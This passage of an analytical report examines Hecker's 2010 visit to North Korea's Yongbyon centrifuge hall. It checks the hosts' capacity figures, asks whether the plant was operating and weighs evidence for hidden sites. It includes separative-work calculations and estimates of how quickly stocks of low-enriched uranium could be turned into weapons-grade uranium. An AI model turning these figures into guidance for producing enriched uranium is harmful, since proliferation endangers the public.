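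The conversion also hurt the plutonium programme, since North Korea had given up the workshop that made its reactor's fuel. Jeffrey Lewis was struck mainly by the location. "We all thought it would be some secret tunnel under a mountain," he wrote. North Korea had instead used an emptied workshop in the country's best-known nuclear complex.

### How the news reached Washington and the public

Hecker later wrote that the political meaning of the hall did not sink in until the long drive back to Pyongyang, where the team met Ri Yong Ho of the Foreign Ministry. A ministry host reminded them that North Korea had said in 2009 that it would build a reactor and enrich the fuel for it, and that nobody had believed it, "including you, Dr. Hecker".

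The next day, Saturday 13 November, Hecker told reporters waiting at Beijing airport about the reactor but did not mention the centrifuges. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 November, 2010* (2010), a digest of regional news, includes the resulting story that North Korea had begun work on a reactor of 25 to 30 megawatts, which would probably take several years to finish. The public did not learn about the centrifuges, the more surprising part of the visit, for another week.

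Hecker explained the omission in the draft message he wrote that same Saturday to Stephen Bosworth, the US special representative for North Korea policy, and the diplomat Sung Kim. He did not intend to publish anything about enrichment until he had briefed them and other officials. The one-page message, which the State Department released in 2015, already contains most of the important figures, including the 2,000 centrifuges and the 8,000 kg SWU. It also contains his first calculation of what the plant could produce in a year, which was about two tonnes of reactor fuel, or about 40 kg of 90% HEU if North Korea reconfigured it. He promised a separate account of the political discussions.

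In the days after the visit, Hecker privately informed the White House. By the time the New York Times published an interview with him on 20 November, the White House had started to brief allies and members of Congress. Hecker released his trip report the same day through the newspaper and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation.

As the news spread, reports became less cautious than Hecker had been about whether the plant was operating. He had told the Times that he could not verify that it was producing LEU and that there were "reasons to question whether that's true". AFP included this, but opened its report with centrifuges "already installed and running". CNN later stated as a fact that the plant was producing LEU. Hecker also became less cautious. In his Foreign Affairs article of 9 December he described the machines as "apparently fully operational", although he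 had written in the trip report that the team could not confirm this.

Unnamed American officials told the Times that they had been watching the area by satellite, but would not confirm whether they had known about the plant. Pritchard said that "the intel agencies dropped the ball". In Seoul on 22 November, Bosworth (2010), in *Remarks Following Meeting with Foreign Minister Kim Sung-hwan*, called the plant a violation of resolution 1874 and of the 2005 joint statement, but said that the news was not a crisis. He said that the United States was not surprised, because it had followed North Korea's enrichment ambitions for years, which is not a claim that it knew about this hall. He had raised enrichment in Pyongyang in December 2009.

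On 23 November Hecker and Carlin briefed Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and spoke publicly at the Korea Economic Institute. Pritchard and Finneman moderated the event, which the institute had billed as *North Korea Builds a Light Water Reactor*. An exchange of fire between the two Koreas dominated the news that day.

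## Checking the figures the hosts gave

The process engineer gave the visitors about half a dozen figures, most of which depend on one another. The number and type of centrifuges determine the plant's capacity. That capacity, together with the enrichment of the product and the tails, determines how much enriched uranium the plant produces. If the hosts had invented the figures carelessly, some would probably contradict others.

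### Four SWU a machine

The hosts claimed a capacity of 8,000 kg SWU a year from 2,000 centrifuges, or 4 kg SWU a year for each machine. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, puts the P-1 at 2 to 3 and the P-2 at 5 to 6. The claimed figure is therefore too high for a P-1 and a little low for a P-2.

The difference between the two designs comes mainly from speed. In theory, the most work a centrifuge can do rises with the fourth power of its wall speed, but only in proportion to its length. An aluminium rotor can reach about 350 metres per second, and Glaser uses 485 for maraging steel, which makes the theoretical maximum about 3.7 times higher for each metre of rotor. Real machines gain less, because a very fast spin nearly empties the middle of the rotor of gas. Even so, a P-2 does about twice the work of a P-1, although its rotor is half as long.

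*North Korea's Estimated Stocks of Plutonium and Weapon-Grade Uranium* (Albright and Walrond, 2012) offers a reason for the low figure. Urenco got about 5 kg SWU a year from each G-2 in the 1970s, but papers Khan passed to Libya list 4 for a P-2 in a cascade. Khan's reasoning is unknown. Rotors made of poorer steel may have to spin more slowly, and some machines in any cascade fail. Albright and Walrond think an advanced industrial country would lose a few percent this way and North Korea perhaps 20% or more. They therefore treat 4 as the most a North Korean P-2 would average, which makes 8,000 kg SWU a year an upper limit for the plant.

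The engineer's other answers also fit a P-2. Glaser describes the G-2's steel rotor as having two segments, which a single bellows would join. The P-1 apparently has four segments, which would need three joints.

The size of the casings was less help in telling whether the machines were P-1s or P-2s. Henderson (2010), in *Centrifuges in North Korea Force a Recalculation of Iran's Nuclear Progress*, wrote that machines about six feet tall were roughly the height of a P-1, and called them P-2s because the engineer had denied that they were P-1s. But Glaser puts the length of the P-1's rotor alone at about 1.8 metres (six feet), so its casing should be taller. A centrifuge expert whom Albright and Walrond consulted gave dimensions that add up to about 1.5 metres for a P-2, and thought Hecker's 1.8 metres "a little long" unless the machines stood on pedestals. The expert also said that the two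 types of casing differ in diameter by only about 15 millimetres, and doubted that Hecker could have seen the difference.

In 2011 the IAEA interviewed Hecker and reviewed what he had seen. It found the layout and casings "broadly consistent" with a design that had spread through a clandestine network, according to the passage quoted in the Foreign Policy Association's *Proof in the Pudding*. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, took this as an apparent endorsement of the P-2. However, the IAEA was assessing the same tour and added no new observation. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011) pointed out that the relevant paragraphs describe information North Korea had given Hecker.

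### From separative work to kilograms

The next check is how much uranium the plant could make. For a plant that splits a feed F into a product P and tails W, the separative work is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_p) + W\,V(x_w) - F\,V(x_f), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. Physicists chose the function V so that a machine's rating does not depend on how enriched its gas already is. That is why one figure, 8,000, can serve for both reactor fuel and bomb material.

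The hosts gave 3.5% for the product and 0.27% for the tails. Natural uranium, the feed, contains 0.711% by weight, as FAS's *Separation Theory* notes. No uranium-235 disappears, so each kilogram of product needs (3.5 − 0.27) / (0.711 − 0.27) = 7.324 kg of feed and leaves 6.324 kg of tails. The work for that kilogram is

$$3.085 + 6.324 \times 5.880 - 7.324 \times 4.869 \approx 4.6 \text{ SWU}$$

At 4.6 SWU per kilogram, a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year would produce about 1.7 tonnes of LEU a year. Uranium enriched to 90% takes 202 SWU and 203 kg of feed per kilogram, so the same capacity would produce about 40 kg of HEU a year.

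Hecker wrote "up to 2 tonnes" of LEU and "up to 40 kg" of HEU. The HEU figure agrees with the calculation, and the LEU figure is about 15% high. The most likely explanation is rounding or a different assumption about the tails, the depleted uranium left as waste. Leaving more uranium-235 in the tails reduces the separative work needed per kilogram of product but requires more feed. Olli Heinonen's estimate for 38 North, that a hall of this capacity could produce 2.2 tonnes of LEU or 47 kg of HEU a year, corresponds to tails of about 0.4% uranium-235.

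| Tails | SWU per kg at 3.5% | LEU a year | Natural uranium needed for the LEU | SWU per kg at 90% | HEU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% (the hosts' figure) | 4.6 | 1.7 t | 13 t | 202 | 40 kg |
| 0.40% | 3.6 | 2.2 t | 22 t | 170 | 47 kg |

ISIS's *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* estimated a similar output by a different method, scaling up from Iran's Natanz plant. Natanz was getting about 3,500 kg SWU a year and making 133 kg of LEU hexafluoride a month. A plant with twice the capacity might make 270 kg a month, or about 2.2 tonnes of uranium a year.

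The LEU was meant for the new reactor. Hecker's trip report gives the reactor's first core as four tonnes of uranium, but his message of 13 November gives it as four tonnes of uranium oxide, which contains about 3.5 tonnes of uranium. At 1.7 tonnes a year, the plant would need 24 to 28 months to enrich that much. Even if it had been working at full capacity on the day of the visit, it would have finished between late 2012 and spring 2013, and the engineers would still have had to turn the uranium into fuel. The hosts' figures therefore left almost no chance of the reactor running in 2012.

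After the first core, the reactor would need about 1.2 tonnes of fuel a year. This assumes that it produces 100 megawatts of heat all year, or 36,500 megawatt-days, and that a tonne of fuel yields about 30,000 megawatt-days, an ordinary figure for this enrichment. The plant had somewhat more capacity than the reactor needed, which fits its stated purpose but also leaves a surplus.

### Room for 2,000 machines

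The hosts said each hall held 1,000 centrifuges, and the visitors saw them arranged in three lines of pairs, or about 167 pairs in a line. If a hall was 50 metres long, as the hosts said, each line would have one pair every 30 centimetres, and casings 20 centimetres wide would stand about 10 centimetres apart. This fits Hecker's description of the pairs as closely spaced. Satellite images show a building about 120 metres long, enough for two 50-metre halls with 20 metres left for the control room and other rooms.

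Visitors could have detected a large exaggeration this way. With only 1,000 machines in the whole plant, the pairs would have stood 60 centimetres apart, and the gaps would have been twice as wide as the casings. They would probably have noticed this when looking down on the lines, but they could not have told 1,800 machines from 2,000.

The figure of six cascades is harder to test, since Hecker could not count the machines in each. Dividing the 2,000 centrifuges evenly gives about 333 per cascade. Albright and Walrond report that a letter from Khan, found at a South African engineering firm, described P-2 cascades of 344 machines. They add that ISIS later confirmed this number for Yongbyon, which would bring the total to 2,064, but they do not say how ISIS confirmed it. The closeness of 344 to 333 is suggestive, but two of the 164-machine cascades that Khan supplied to Libya and Iran would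 make 328, which is closer still.

Only the spacing test relies on something the visitors saw. The other tests compare the hosts' statements with one another and with foreign designs that North Korea had. By Khan's own account, his laboratory gave North Korea cascade designs in the 1990s for making LEU. The claimed capacity of 8,000 kg SWU a year is exactly 2,000 times the 4 kg SWU in Khan's papers. The plant was a few days old, so nobody could have measured a year's output. The 8,000 was almost certainly a design figure, and the 3.5% and 0.27% may have been too. An engineer with those papers could have worked out all three before installing any rotors. The agreement between the figures is good evidence that the hosts understood their plant, but no evidence that it had enriched anything.

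### Whether the machines were running

Hecker asked if the plant was operating and got an emphatic yes, which he wrote was "not inconsistent" with what he saw. That answer could mean anything from rotors spinning in a vacuum, to one cascade filled with gas, to all six at full output.

A quick start was physically possible. In Glaser's simulations of a 164-machine P-1 cascade, product enrichment settled within 24 to 48 hours after a change of feed. A cascade that was working properly could therefore have been producing uranium enriched to 3.5% a few days after completion. Getting a cascade to work properly takes far longer, because the operators have to find leaks and bring hundreds of rotors up to speed without wrecking them. Hecker noted that cascades of this size usually need much more time, but still concluded that North Korea had either done it or was most likely able to do it soon.

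By March 2011, Hecker had still not settled whether the plant was running. In an article the American Physical Society published that month, he wrote that the hurried pace and limited access had left the visitors uncertain, and that the scene fitted "a partially or fully operational facility". An idle plant would have looked much the same, because the casings hid the rotors and the control room displays could be lit without any gas in the cascades.

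Albright and Walrond noted that Hecker did not report hearing the hum of the frequency converters. This is weak evidence that the centrifuges were not running, since he was behind windows and may not have thought the noise worth recording. Albright and Walrond also pointed out that the tops of the machines were in place and the pipes attached, so the centrifuges could have been running.

Heinonen raised a different doubt in his 2021 article for 38 North. He argued that North Korean engineers are normally precise and that by calling the plant "operational" rather than operating, they probably meant it was ready to run. The senior official used that word in his opening speech. But Hecker later asked whether the plant was operating at the time, and the same official told him before he left that it was enriching uranium. Both answers went through an interpreter. Heinonen's distinction explains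 the speech better than the replies to direct questions.

Later events are better evidence of a slow start. Albright and Walrond report that in late 2011 North Korea admitted to start-up problems, which it blamed on defects in the plant and a lack of experience. Heinonen's satellite images also show that a neighbouring building, suited to handling UF6 cylinders, was under substantial renovation during 2011. He estimated that the hall should have been able to start enriching gradually in 2012. That date is an assumption for calculating the plant's maximum output, so it does not prove that nothing ran earlier. One or two cascades could have been working in November 2010 and then had problems for a year, but the evidence fits a later start equally well.

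Full production would also have left traces outside the hall. The table's 13 tonnes of natural uranium would arrive each year as about 19 tonnes of UF6, and most of it would leave as depleted waste. Worn-out rotors would need replacing. Heinonen looked for shipments of cylinders and centrifuges in images up to 2021 and found none, although there were long gaps between the images and North Korea may have hidden the shipments.

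### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Hecker's figure of 40 kg of HEU assumes that North Korea would first reconfigure the plant by connecting cascades in series, so that the product of one fed the next and the tails went back to a lower cascade. North Korea could instead run the LEU through the same cascades again. Glaser modelled both methods for P-1 machines. In his simulation, a second pass raised 3.5% uranium to about 16%, and a third raised that to about 91%.

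Repeated feeding is wasteful because each pass discards tails that still contain a lot of uranium-235. Glaser found that producing a kilogram of weapons-grade material from natural uranium took 387 SWU by repeated feeding, against 165 SWU with cascades re-piped in series. A plant with a capacity of 8,000 kg SWU a year could therefore produce about 21 kg a year by repeated feeding or 48 kg by re-piping.

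If the owner already has a stock of LEU, repeated feeding takes only 45 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, but it uses 90 kg of LEU for each kilogram. Yongbyon could then turn a year's production of LEU into about 19 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly 40 days, close to the 20 kg that Albright and Walrond assume for a weapon. Cascades in series would produce about 54 kg from the same stock, but they would need more than four months, plus the time to rearrange the pipes. These figures are rough because Yongbyon's cascades were larger than the ones Glaser modelled and probably used a different machine.

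Albright and Walrond describe another possibility, in which the Yongbyon plant would keep making LEU without any changes to the hall, and a second plant of about 1,000 P-2s elsewhere would finish the enrichment.

This weakens the official's assurance that the control-room monitors showed cascades set up for LEU. That may have been true, but the same cascades could make HEU without being reconfigured if their product were repeatedly fed back through them. A reading of the product's enrichment would have been more informative, if the visitors could have trusted the hosts' instruments.

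An inspector with independent equipment could have answered both questions. At the claimed capacity, the product cylinder would gain about 7 kg of UF6 a day, and the feed cylinders would lose about 50 kg. Two weighings a day apart would have shown whether the plant was producing, and roughly how much. Uranium-235 also gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a detector on the product pipe, together with a gas pressure reading, would have shown the enrichment. These measurements would only have shown what the plant was doing at the time. With a stock of LEU, the operators could switch to producing HEU and make enough for a weapon within weeks, so inspectors would have needed to leave their instruments in place or return often.

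## What the hall implied about earlier and hidden sites

The hosts' figures described one building, but Hecker and most of the analysts who read his report concluded that North Korea must have done much of the work earlier, in places he had not seen. Their reason was that no country goes from nothing to 2,000 centrifuges in nineteen months. That conclusion is hard to dispute. But people used the same argument for four separate claims, each with weaker support than the one before: that North Korea had a research and test site, that it had a centrifuge factory, that the machines had already stood in another plant, and that a parallel plant was making HEU.

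### Nineteen months in Building 4

IAEA inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras at Yongbyon on 15 April 2009, a date that does not depend on the hosts' account. The IAEA's *Aplicación de salvaguardias en la República Popular Democrática de Corea* (2011), the Spanish text of its September 2011 report on North Korea, gives that day as the agency's last access to the fuel fabrication plant, which includes Building 4, and places all construction work for the enrichment plant after that date.

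Hecker arrived 576 days later. To install 2,000 centrifuges in that time, workers would have had to put in three or four every day. The actual pace must have been faster, because they first had to strip the building and rebuild its interior. A trained crew with a stock of finished machines could perhaps have kept up that pace.

The UN Panel of Experts, which monitors the sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council, called North Korea's claim to have designed, made and tested the centrifuges since April 2009 "unrealistic". In its *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011), the Panel said a centrifuge has around 100 separate components, many of which need specialist production techniques. The hall would then have contained some 200,000 parts.

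Extra money and workers shorten only some of the steps. Heinonen's rule of thumb is three years for testing single machines, small cascades and full cascades before work starts on a demonstration plant. Testing whether a rotor will last a year takes a year. Operators need practice on a working cascade, which requires UF6. The Panel, citing the International Panel on Fissile Materials, gives 10 to 20 years as the usual time from first research to a working industrial-scale pilot plant.

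Nobody had seen any of this earlier work at Yongbyon, but the IAEA's monitoring there between 2007 and 2009 covered only four installations: the fuel fabrication plant, the reprocessing plant, the 5-megawatt reactor and its unfinished 50-megawatt successor. North Korea therefore did the earlier work outside those four installations. It probably did the work outside Yongbyon, but the lack of reports from inspectors does not prove that. Hecker (2011) was also tentative, writing in *Pyongyang advances its nuclear program while talks remain stalled*, the slides for a talk in South Korea, that the configuration he saw was "likely tested outside Yongbyon".

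The inspectors found one possible trace of enrichment work in July 2007, when they first saw a small research apparatus for making uranium tetrafluoride by a dry process. This fits what the engineers told Hecker three years later about a less corrosive method that they also used for UF6. But Yongbyon also needed tetrafluoride to make metal fuel for its old reactor, so the apparatus alone was not a sign of enrichment.

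### Iran as a yardstick

Iran was the obvious comparison because it had also learned centrifuge technology from Khan. Hecker wrote in a footnote to his trip report that Iran had taken about 20 years to procure, build and operate cascades of this size. At the briefing on 23 November he said that North Korea's programme was more advanced than Iran's, and Crail quotes him as saying, "I would not go to Iran if I were North Korea."

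Iran's 20 years start with its first efforts to obtain the technology, while North Korea's 19 months start with a disabled workshop, so comparing the two periods directly exaggerates North Korea's speed. According to the UN Panel, Khan indicated that North Korean technicians had access to his laboratory as early as 1993 or 1994. Counted from then, North Korea took about 17 years to build the hall Hecker saw, which is slightly faster than Iran and well within the Panel's range of 10 to 20 years. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that North Korea had been working on centrifuges since the 1990s. If so, its progress was not remarkably fast, and a second full-sized plant is not needed to explain it.

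The comparison also exaggerates North Korea's lead in performance. North Korea claimed 4 kg SWU a year per centrifuge, which was probably a design figure, while Iran's working centrifuges averaged about 1 in actual operation. Only about half of Iran's roughly 8,000 installed centrifuges were working, so a visitor looking through a window at Natanz, Iran's main plant, would have seen about twice as many centrifuges as were working.

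Inspectors could also check how highly Iran was enriching uranium. The IAEA (2010) had taken many environmental samples at Natanz since February 2007. The samples indicated enrichment below 5%, apart from a few particles between 5.0% and 7.1%, which the agency asked Iran to explain. The agency had no samples from the Yongbyon hall.

Some of Iran's delays had nothing to do with how hard centrifuges are to build. Iran suspended enrichment for much of the time between late 2003 and early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments. It may also have lost machines to sabotage. The title of a December 2010 report by Albright, Brannan and Christina Walrond (listed in ISIS's *All Reports*) raised the possibility that the Stuxnet worm had knocked out 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. North Korea might have progressed faster simply because nobody interrupted it.

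### A research site and a factory

The claim that North Korea had a research and test site is the safest of the four. Without one, either North Korea filled a hall with 2,000 machines of a type it had never run, or somebody else did the testing. North Koreans had trained in Pakistan on Pakistani machines, but a copy made in North Korea from whatever steel was available would have needed its own tests. The UN Panel strongly believed that the machines were "produced and demonstrated at an undisclosed facility and either rapidly moved to or replicated" in the hall.

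The case for a factory is nearly as good, though foreign purchases offer a more serious alternative. In *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, his statement to a Senate committee on 16 February 2011, the US Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, judged that North Korea could not have built and started the plant in "less than 20 months" without previous "research, development, testing, fabrication, and assembly or without receiving outside assistance" (Clapper, 2011). The natural reading is that North Korea needed either a long programme of its own or help from abroad, and it would not have needed a factory if it bought its centrifuges complete.

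It is unclear who could have sold North Korea 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker worried about cooperation with Iran, Khan's only other customer known to be running centrifuges in large numbers. But according to Crail, Heinonen said on 22 November 2010 that Iran did not appear to have made progress with its own version of the P-2. If Iran could not make P-2s for itself, it could hardly have supplied them to North Korea.

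North Korea bought parts and tools, and the Panel added several cases to those already known. In 2003 North Korea tried to import an inverter and power supplies, and it illegally imported vacuum pumps that the IAEA saw at Yongbyon in 2007. In 2010 it reportedly obtained two computer-controlled machine tools. The IAEA also reported attempts to buy vacuum components, electronics and machine tools from a wide range of suppliers. All of this equipment has other uses, including in missile production, but it suggests that North Korea was making its own centrifuges, since a buyer of finished ones would have little need for machine tools.

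North Korea could have made its centrifuges at several sites, and these need not have been nuclear facilities. If the missile industry ran the programme, as Albright thought it might, North Korea could have formed rotors in one missile workshop, made bearings in another and assembled the machines in a third. Analysts who searched satellite images for a centrifuge factory could then have been looking for a separate site that did not exist.

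Both claims would be weaker if the hall was not a real enrichment plant. Hecker saw casings, pipes and lit screens, but no rotors. North Korea could have filled a hall with empty casings using little more than aluminium tubing and pipe fitters. Hardly anyone argued that the hall was a sham. According to the Panel, most experts thought it might be working as the engineers said, and a few were sceptical. One raised "a few puzzling issues", including the diameter of the centrifuges and the number in each cascade, which did not match a P-2 plant as well as he would have expected.

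A half-ready plant, with rotors installed but never run together on UF6, is more plausible than a sham. North Korea would still have needed a factory to make the rotors and a site to test the design, but not an experienced crew or a large stock of UF6. The hall is therefore evidence of earlier sites even if the plant was not running, as long as the casings had rotors inside.

### Whether the machines came from an earlier plant

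Hecker went further at his briefing on 23 November, saying that the centrifuges must originally have stood in a plant elsewhere before North Korea moved them to Yongbyon. This would explain how the hosts could claim the plant was working within days of finishing it, since the crew would have been restarting machines it already knew.

North Korea could also have copied a smaller installation. It could have tested its design in one or two cascades, stockpiled new machines for several years, and then installed them directly in Building 4. A factory that started soon after the purchases of 2003 would have needed to make only about one centrifuge a day to have 2,000 ready. The Panel left both possibilities open when it wrote "moved to or replicated". Clapper did not mention a move in his statement.

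Moving a plant would also have been risky, because workers would have had to disconnect, transport and reconnect 2,000 finely balanced machines. The best evidence against a move came a year later, when North Korea reportedly blamed start-up problems on defects and a lack of experience. A crew that had already run the same 2,000 machines elsewhere should have had that experience. The admission does not rule out a move, because machines can be damaged in transit, but it fits a first attempt at this scale better. By December 2011, Hecker's slides referred to earlier testing of the configuration and no longer to an earlier plant.

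An earlier plant would not make it more likely that a second plant was running in parallel with Yongbyon, although commentators tended to mention the two together. If North Korea moved the centrifuges to Yongbyon from an earlier site, that site was empty at least until North Korea built more machines, but if it copied an existing plant, that plant may have kept running.

### A parallel plant for bomb material

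Hecker wrote in his trip report that "the greatest concern" was a plant of equal or greater capacity somewhere else, configured to produce HEU. He added that such a plant would be hard to detect, as North Korea had just shown by building one unnoticed in the middle of Yongbyon. This means that the absence of sightings was not reassuring, but it is not evidence that another plant existed. Researchers later identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* shows it under construction in an image from 2002, but analysts in 2010 and 2011 did not have this finding.

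Analysts had three main reasons to suspect that North Korea had another enrichment plant. A factory that had made 2,000 centrifuges could make more. The UN Panel believed that North Korea had pursued enrichment mainly for military purposes, despite its statements about reactor fuel, and a military programme would probably aim to produce highly enriched uranium (HEU). North Korea may also have had Pakistan's plan for an HEU plant. Albright and Brannan thought that the 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon could be part of a system of 3,000, able to produce about 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. If so, the undisclosed plant would have about 1,000 centrifuges, half as many as the Yongbyon hall.

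But Hecker also argued that if North Korea wanted more bombs quickly, it would restart its plutonium reactor, because it had already tested plutonium devices twice and knew how to build them. The plants he saw appeared to him to be designed mainly for civilian power. These points are more relevant to Yongbyon than to a hidden plant, but they make it less likely that HEU was an urgent goal.

The other reason for doubt was a shortage of parts. "They are limited by the materials and the equipment," Hecker said at the briefing. In his trip report, he described the supply of special materials and parts, such as maraging steel and bearings, as the only limit on North Korea's ability to build more centrifuges. International controls cover most of these goods. Each centrifuge at Yongbyon used a set of them, and a parallel plant would have needed thousands more sets.

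Known aluminium purchases give a rough check on whether North Korea could have built a second plant. The Panel estimated that the Russian tubes were enough for 2,700 P-2 centrifuges. Since a P-2's rotor is made of steel, the tubes would have become casings. Yongbyon needed 2,000 casings, which would have left enough for about 700 more machines, fewer than the 1,000 that Albright and Brannan's larger system required. The Panel describes a second shipment, of British-made tubing for 4,000 machines, only as an attempted export by a German, so it apparently never arrived. If North Korea had no other source, it could not have built a second plant the size of Yongbyon.

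That condition is weak, and the hall made it weaker. Before the visit, specialists had argued that North Korea could not have a large plant because nobody had noticed it buying enough parts, but the hall held 2,000 centrifuges. The Panel concluded that many of the purchases "probably went undetected". Outsiders had missed the parts for one plant, so they could not be confident that they would have noticed the parts for another. Hecker admitted that little was known about what North Korea could make at home.

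Heinonen (2020) suggests in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium* that the country may also use weaker materials and accept a lower output of enriched uranium. That would ease the shortage of controlled steel, but North Korea would need more machines to do the same separative work, each with its own bearings and magnets.

Sanctions limited the programme, though it is uncertain by how much. The Panel thought that North Korea may have acquired much of the programme before the Security Council adopted its first sanctions in 2006. In that case it may have been drawing on an old stock of parts, which would eventually have run out. Shortages probably restricted how many centrifuges North Korea could build, but in 2011 nobody outside the country knew whether the limit was 2,000, 3,000 or far more.

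### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why the hall was good evidence for an earlier site but poor evidence for a parallel plant.

Suppose that before the visit an analyst gave a 50% chance that North Korea had an earlier site, call it E, where it had developed and tested centrifuges. A country with such a site might have a 50% chance of being able to show a hall like the one at Yongbyon, call it H, by late 2010. A country without one could do so only by buying the machines or by showing a hall that did not work, so give it a 5% chance. Bayes' theorem then gives

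$$P(E \mid H) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.25}{0.275} \approx 0.91$$

An analyst who thought an earlier site 50% likely before the visit should be about 91% sure of it afterwards. One who started at 20% would end at 71%. These results depend mostly on how much likelier the delegation was to see such a hall if an earlier site existed than if it did not, which is assumed here to be ten times. Anyone who thinks that foreign supply or an idle hall is fairly plausible should raise the 5% chance assigned to seeing the hall without an earlier site. If that chance were 25%, the analyst who started at 50% would end at only 67%.

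The factor of ten does not apply to a parallel plant, because a country with a test site and a factory could fit out the Yongbyon hall whether or not it had a second plant. If, for example, the chance of the hall was 50% with a parallel plant and 40% without one, an analyst who started out 50% confident in a parallel plant would end at 56%. If parts were scarce, the hall could even count against a parallel plant, because North Korea would have had fewer centrifuges left for a second site. People who were confident about a parallel plant in 2011 must therefore have relied mostly on something other than the hall, such as their view of North Korea's intentions.

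### The official assessments

In the year after the visit, the UN Panel, the US intelligence agencies and the IAEA assessed what Hecker had seen. The table compares the Panel's May 2011 report and Clapper's statement with Hecker's words on the four claims.

| Claim | Hecker | UN Panel of Experts | Clapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and test site | "Likely" outside Yongbyon | Strongly believed, at an "undisclosed facility" | Likely, if the programme is old |
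| Factory | Little known about home production | Strongly believed, at an "undisclosed facility" | Likely, if the programme is old |
| Earlier plant, machines moved | Must have existed (November 2010) | Moved or copied | No judgement |
| Parallel plant | For HEU, "possible" | "Highly likely", for LEU or HEU | Analysts differed |

Clapper's wording was the most careful. He thought it likely, given the plant's scale, that North Korea had pursued enrichment for an extended period. "If so", there was a "clear prospect" that it had built other enrichment-related facilities. He added that analysts differed on whether other production-scale plants existed. News reports were less cautious. Crail (2011), in *N. Korea Judged to Have More Enrichment Sites*, opened by saying that North Korea was likely maintaining further enrichment facilities, which presents Clapper's conditional prospect as a finding.

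In December 2010 the Security Council asked the Panel to examine Hecker's claims. The Panel produced two documents, one of them a confidential report delivered the following month. Diplomats described that report differently to different news agencies. *UN Urged to Tighten Grip on North Korea's Atomic Program* (2011), a Reuters story carried by the Carnegie Endowment, reported that North Korea "may have" further secret facilities. AFP's *North Korea has secret nuclear sites* (2011) reported that it had at least one secret military facility and that the work had probably begun in the 1990s. According to Crail, China blocked the report's adoption and release, and one diplomat said that China preferred to deal with enrichment through multilateral negotiations.

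The annual report of May 2011 also went unpublished. The National Committee on North Korea's *UN Panel of Experts DPRK 2011 Report* attributes this to disagreement within the sanctions committee. The Panel's report contains the strongest official statement on hidden plants, that it was "highly likely that one or more parallel covert facilities" existed elsewhere, but it presents this as the belief of "Dr. Hecker and many other experts". The Panel was largely passing on the experts' opinion, and it put the case more strongly than Hecker did. By December 2011 he was sure that other centrifuge facilities "must exist", but he called one dedicated to HEU only "possible".

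The Panel, the IAEA and Clapper all relied on the delegation's few minutes at the windows for what was in the hall, so their assessments are not independent confirmations. The Panel had no access to the hall, and the diplomats told Reuters that its January report drew on conversations with Hecker as well as its own investigations. The IAEA interviewed him. Clapper's published statement cites what North Korean officials told "US visitors" about the plant, although his analysts may have had secret information as well.

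The experts behind the Panel's judgement had also been wrong shortly before. In a summer 2010 article that the Panel quotes, Hecker and two colleagues wrote that North Korea was not technically ready to enrich uranium beyond laboratory scale. The hall proved them wrong, which could mean that the programme was older than they had thought or that North Korea worked faster. They mostly concluded that it was older. The time that testing takes is a good reason to think so, but their earlier mistake shows how little they knew about North Korea's workshops.

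The IAEA was more restrained. Its September 2011 report makes no claim about other enrichment plants. In the English text quoted by the Foreign Policy Association, the agency explains that it has "no design information and no access", so it could not confirm how the plant was arranged or whether it was running. Hibbs (2011), in *Reporting to the Board of Governors*, reported that some people at its headquarters still objected to including Hecker's account, complaining that it was unverified third-party information and might legally count as hearsay. Hibbs contrasted the report with one on Israel a year earlier, which contained very little because the agency would not use unofficial claims about Israeli weapons. Other governments welcomed the North Korea report, and one delegate at the UN General Assembly (2011) praised it as "the first of its kind" in the agency's dealings with the country.

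The official reports did contain some evidence independent of Hecker's tour. The IAEA knew from its own inspectors what Building 4 had held until April 2009, and governments had records of North Korean purchases. The most telling evidence came from Libya, which had bought three cylinders of UF6 through Khan's network in 2000 and 2001, the first deliveries of a planned 20 tonnes. The IAEA traced the shipping route and found that all three had been in North Korea first. It sampled the contents and concluded that the natural uranium in the large cylinder was "very likely" North Korean, while the contents of the two small ones probably were not. According to Hibbs, "very likely" is the highest level of confidence the agency's safeguards department assigns to a conclusion.

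If that is right, North Korea could make UF6 before 2001, at a site it had never declared, while inspectors were living at Yongbyon. The cylinders are physical evidence of at least one hidden site, independent of what Hecker saw in the hall. But that site converted uranium into feed gas, and the cylinders don't show where North Korea built or ran its centrifuges.

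## Why North Korea showed the hall, and what it did to negotiations

North Korea had apparently hidden its UF6 production for about a decade, and it could have kept the hall hidden too. Near the end of his trip report, Hecker asked why Pyongyang had decided to show it then. He offered several answers over the following month.

### Possible motives

The simplest explanation is that North Korea wanted to be believed. It had announced enrichment three times in 2009, but most specialists had pictured only a laboratory. A Foreign Ministry host complained to Hecker about this. Hecker (2010) took the complaint seriously, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 20 December that Pyongyang wanted the world to know and that his team were "credible messengers". This explains why North Korea wanted an expert witness, but not what it hoped to gain from being believed.

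The North Korean hosts said the hall was for making reactor fuel. UN sanctions banned even peaceful nuclear assistance, so North Korea had to enrich its own uranium if it wanted a light-water reactor. Hecker thought the country really wanted nuclear electricity, because it had been trying to get light-water reactors since 1985, first from Moscow and then from Washington. He also thought nobody would put a plant for making bomb fuel in a building that foreigners had already inspected, give it a bright blue roof and then invite them back. But he put the burden of proof on North Korea, because it had denied having an enrichment programme during the Six-Party Talks.

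Hecker also saw the tour as a threat. He reasoned that Pyongyang must have known nobody would believe the work had begun in 2009, so it may have been hinting that it had a second route to the bomb. The hosts could hint at this without saying it, by insisting that the plant was for reactor fuel and leaving their visitors to calculate how much HEU it could make, which Hecker did the next day.

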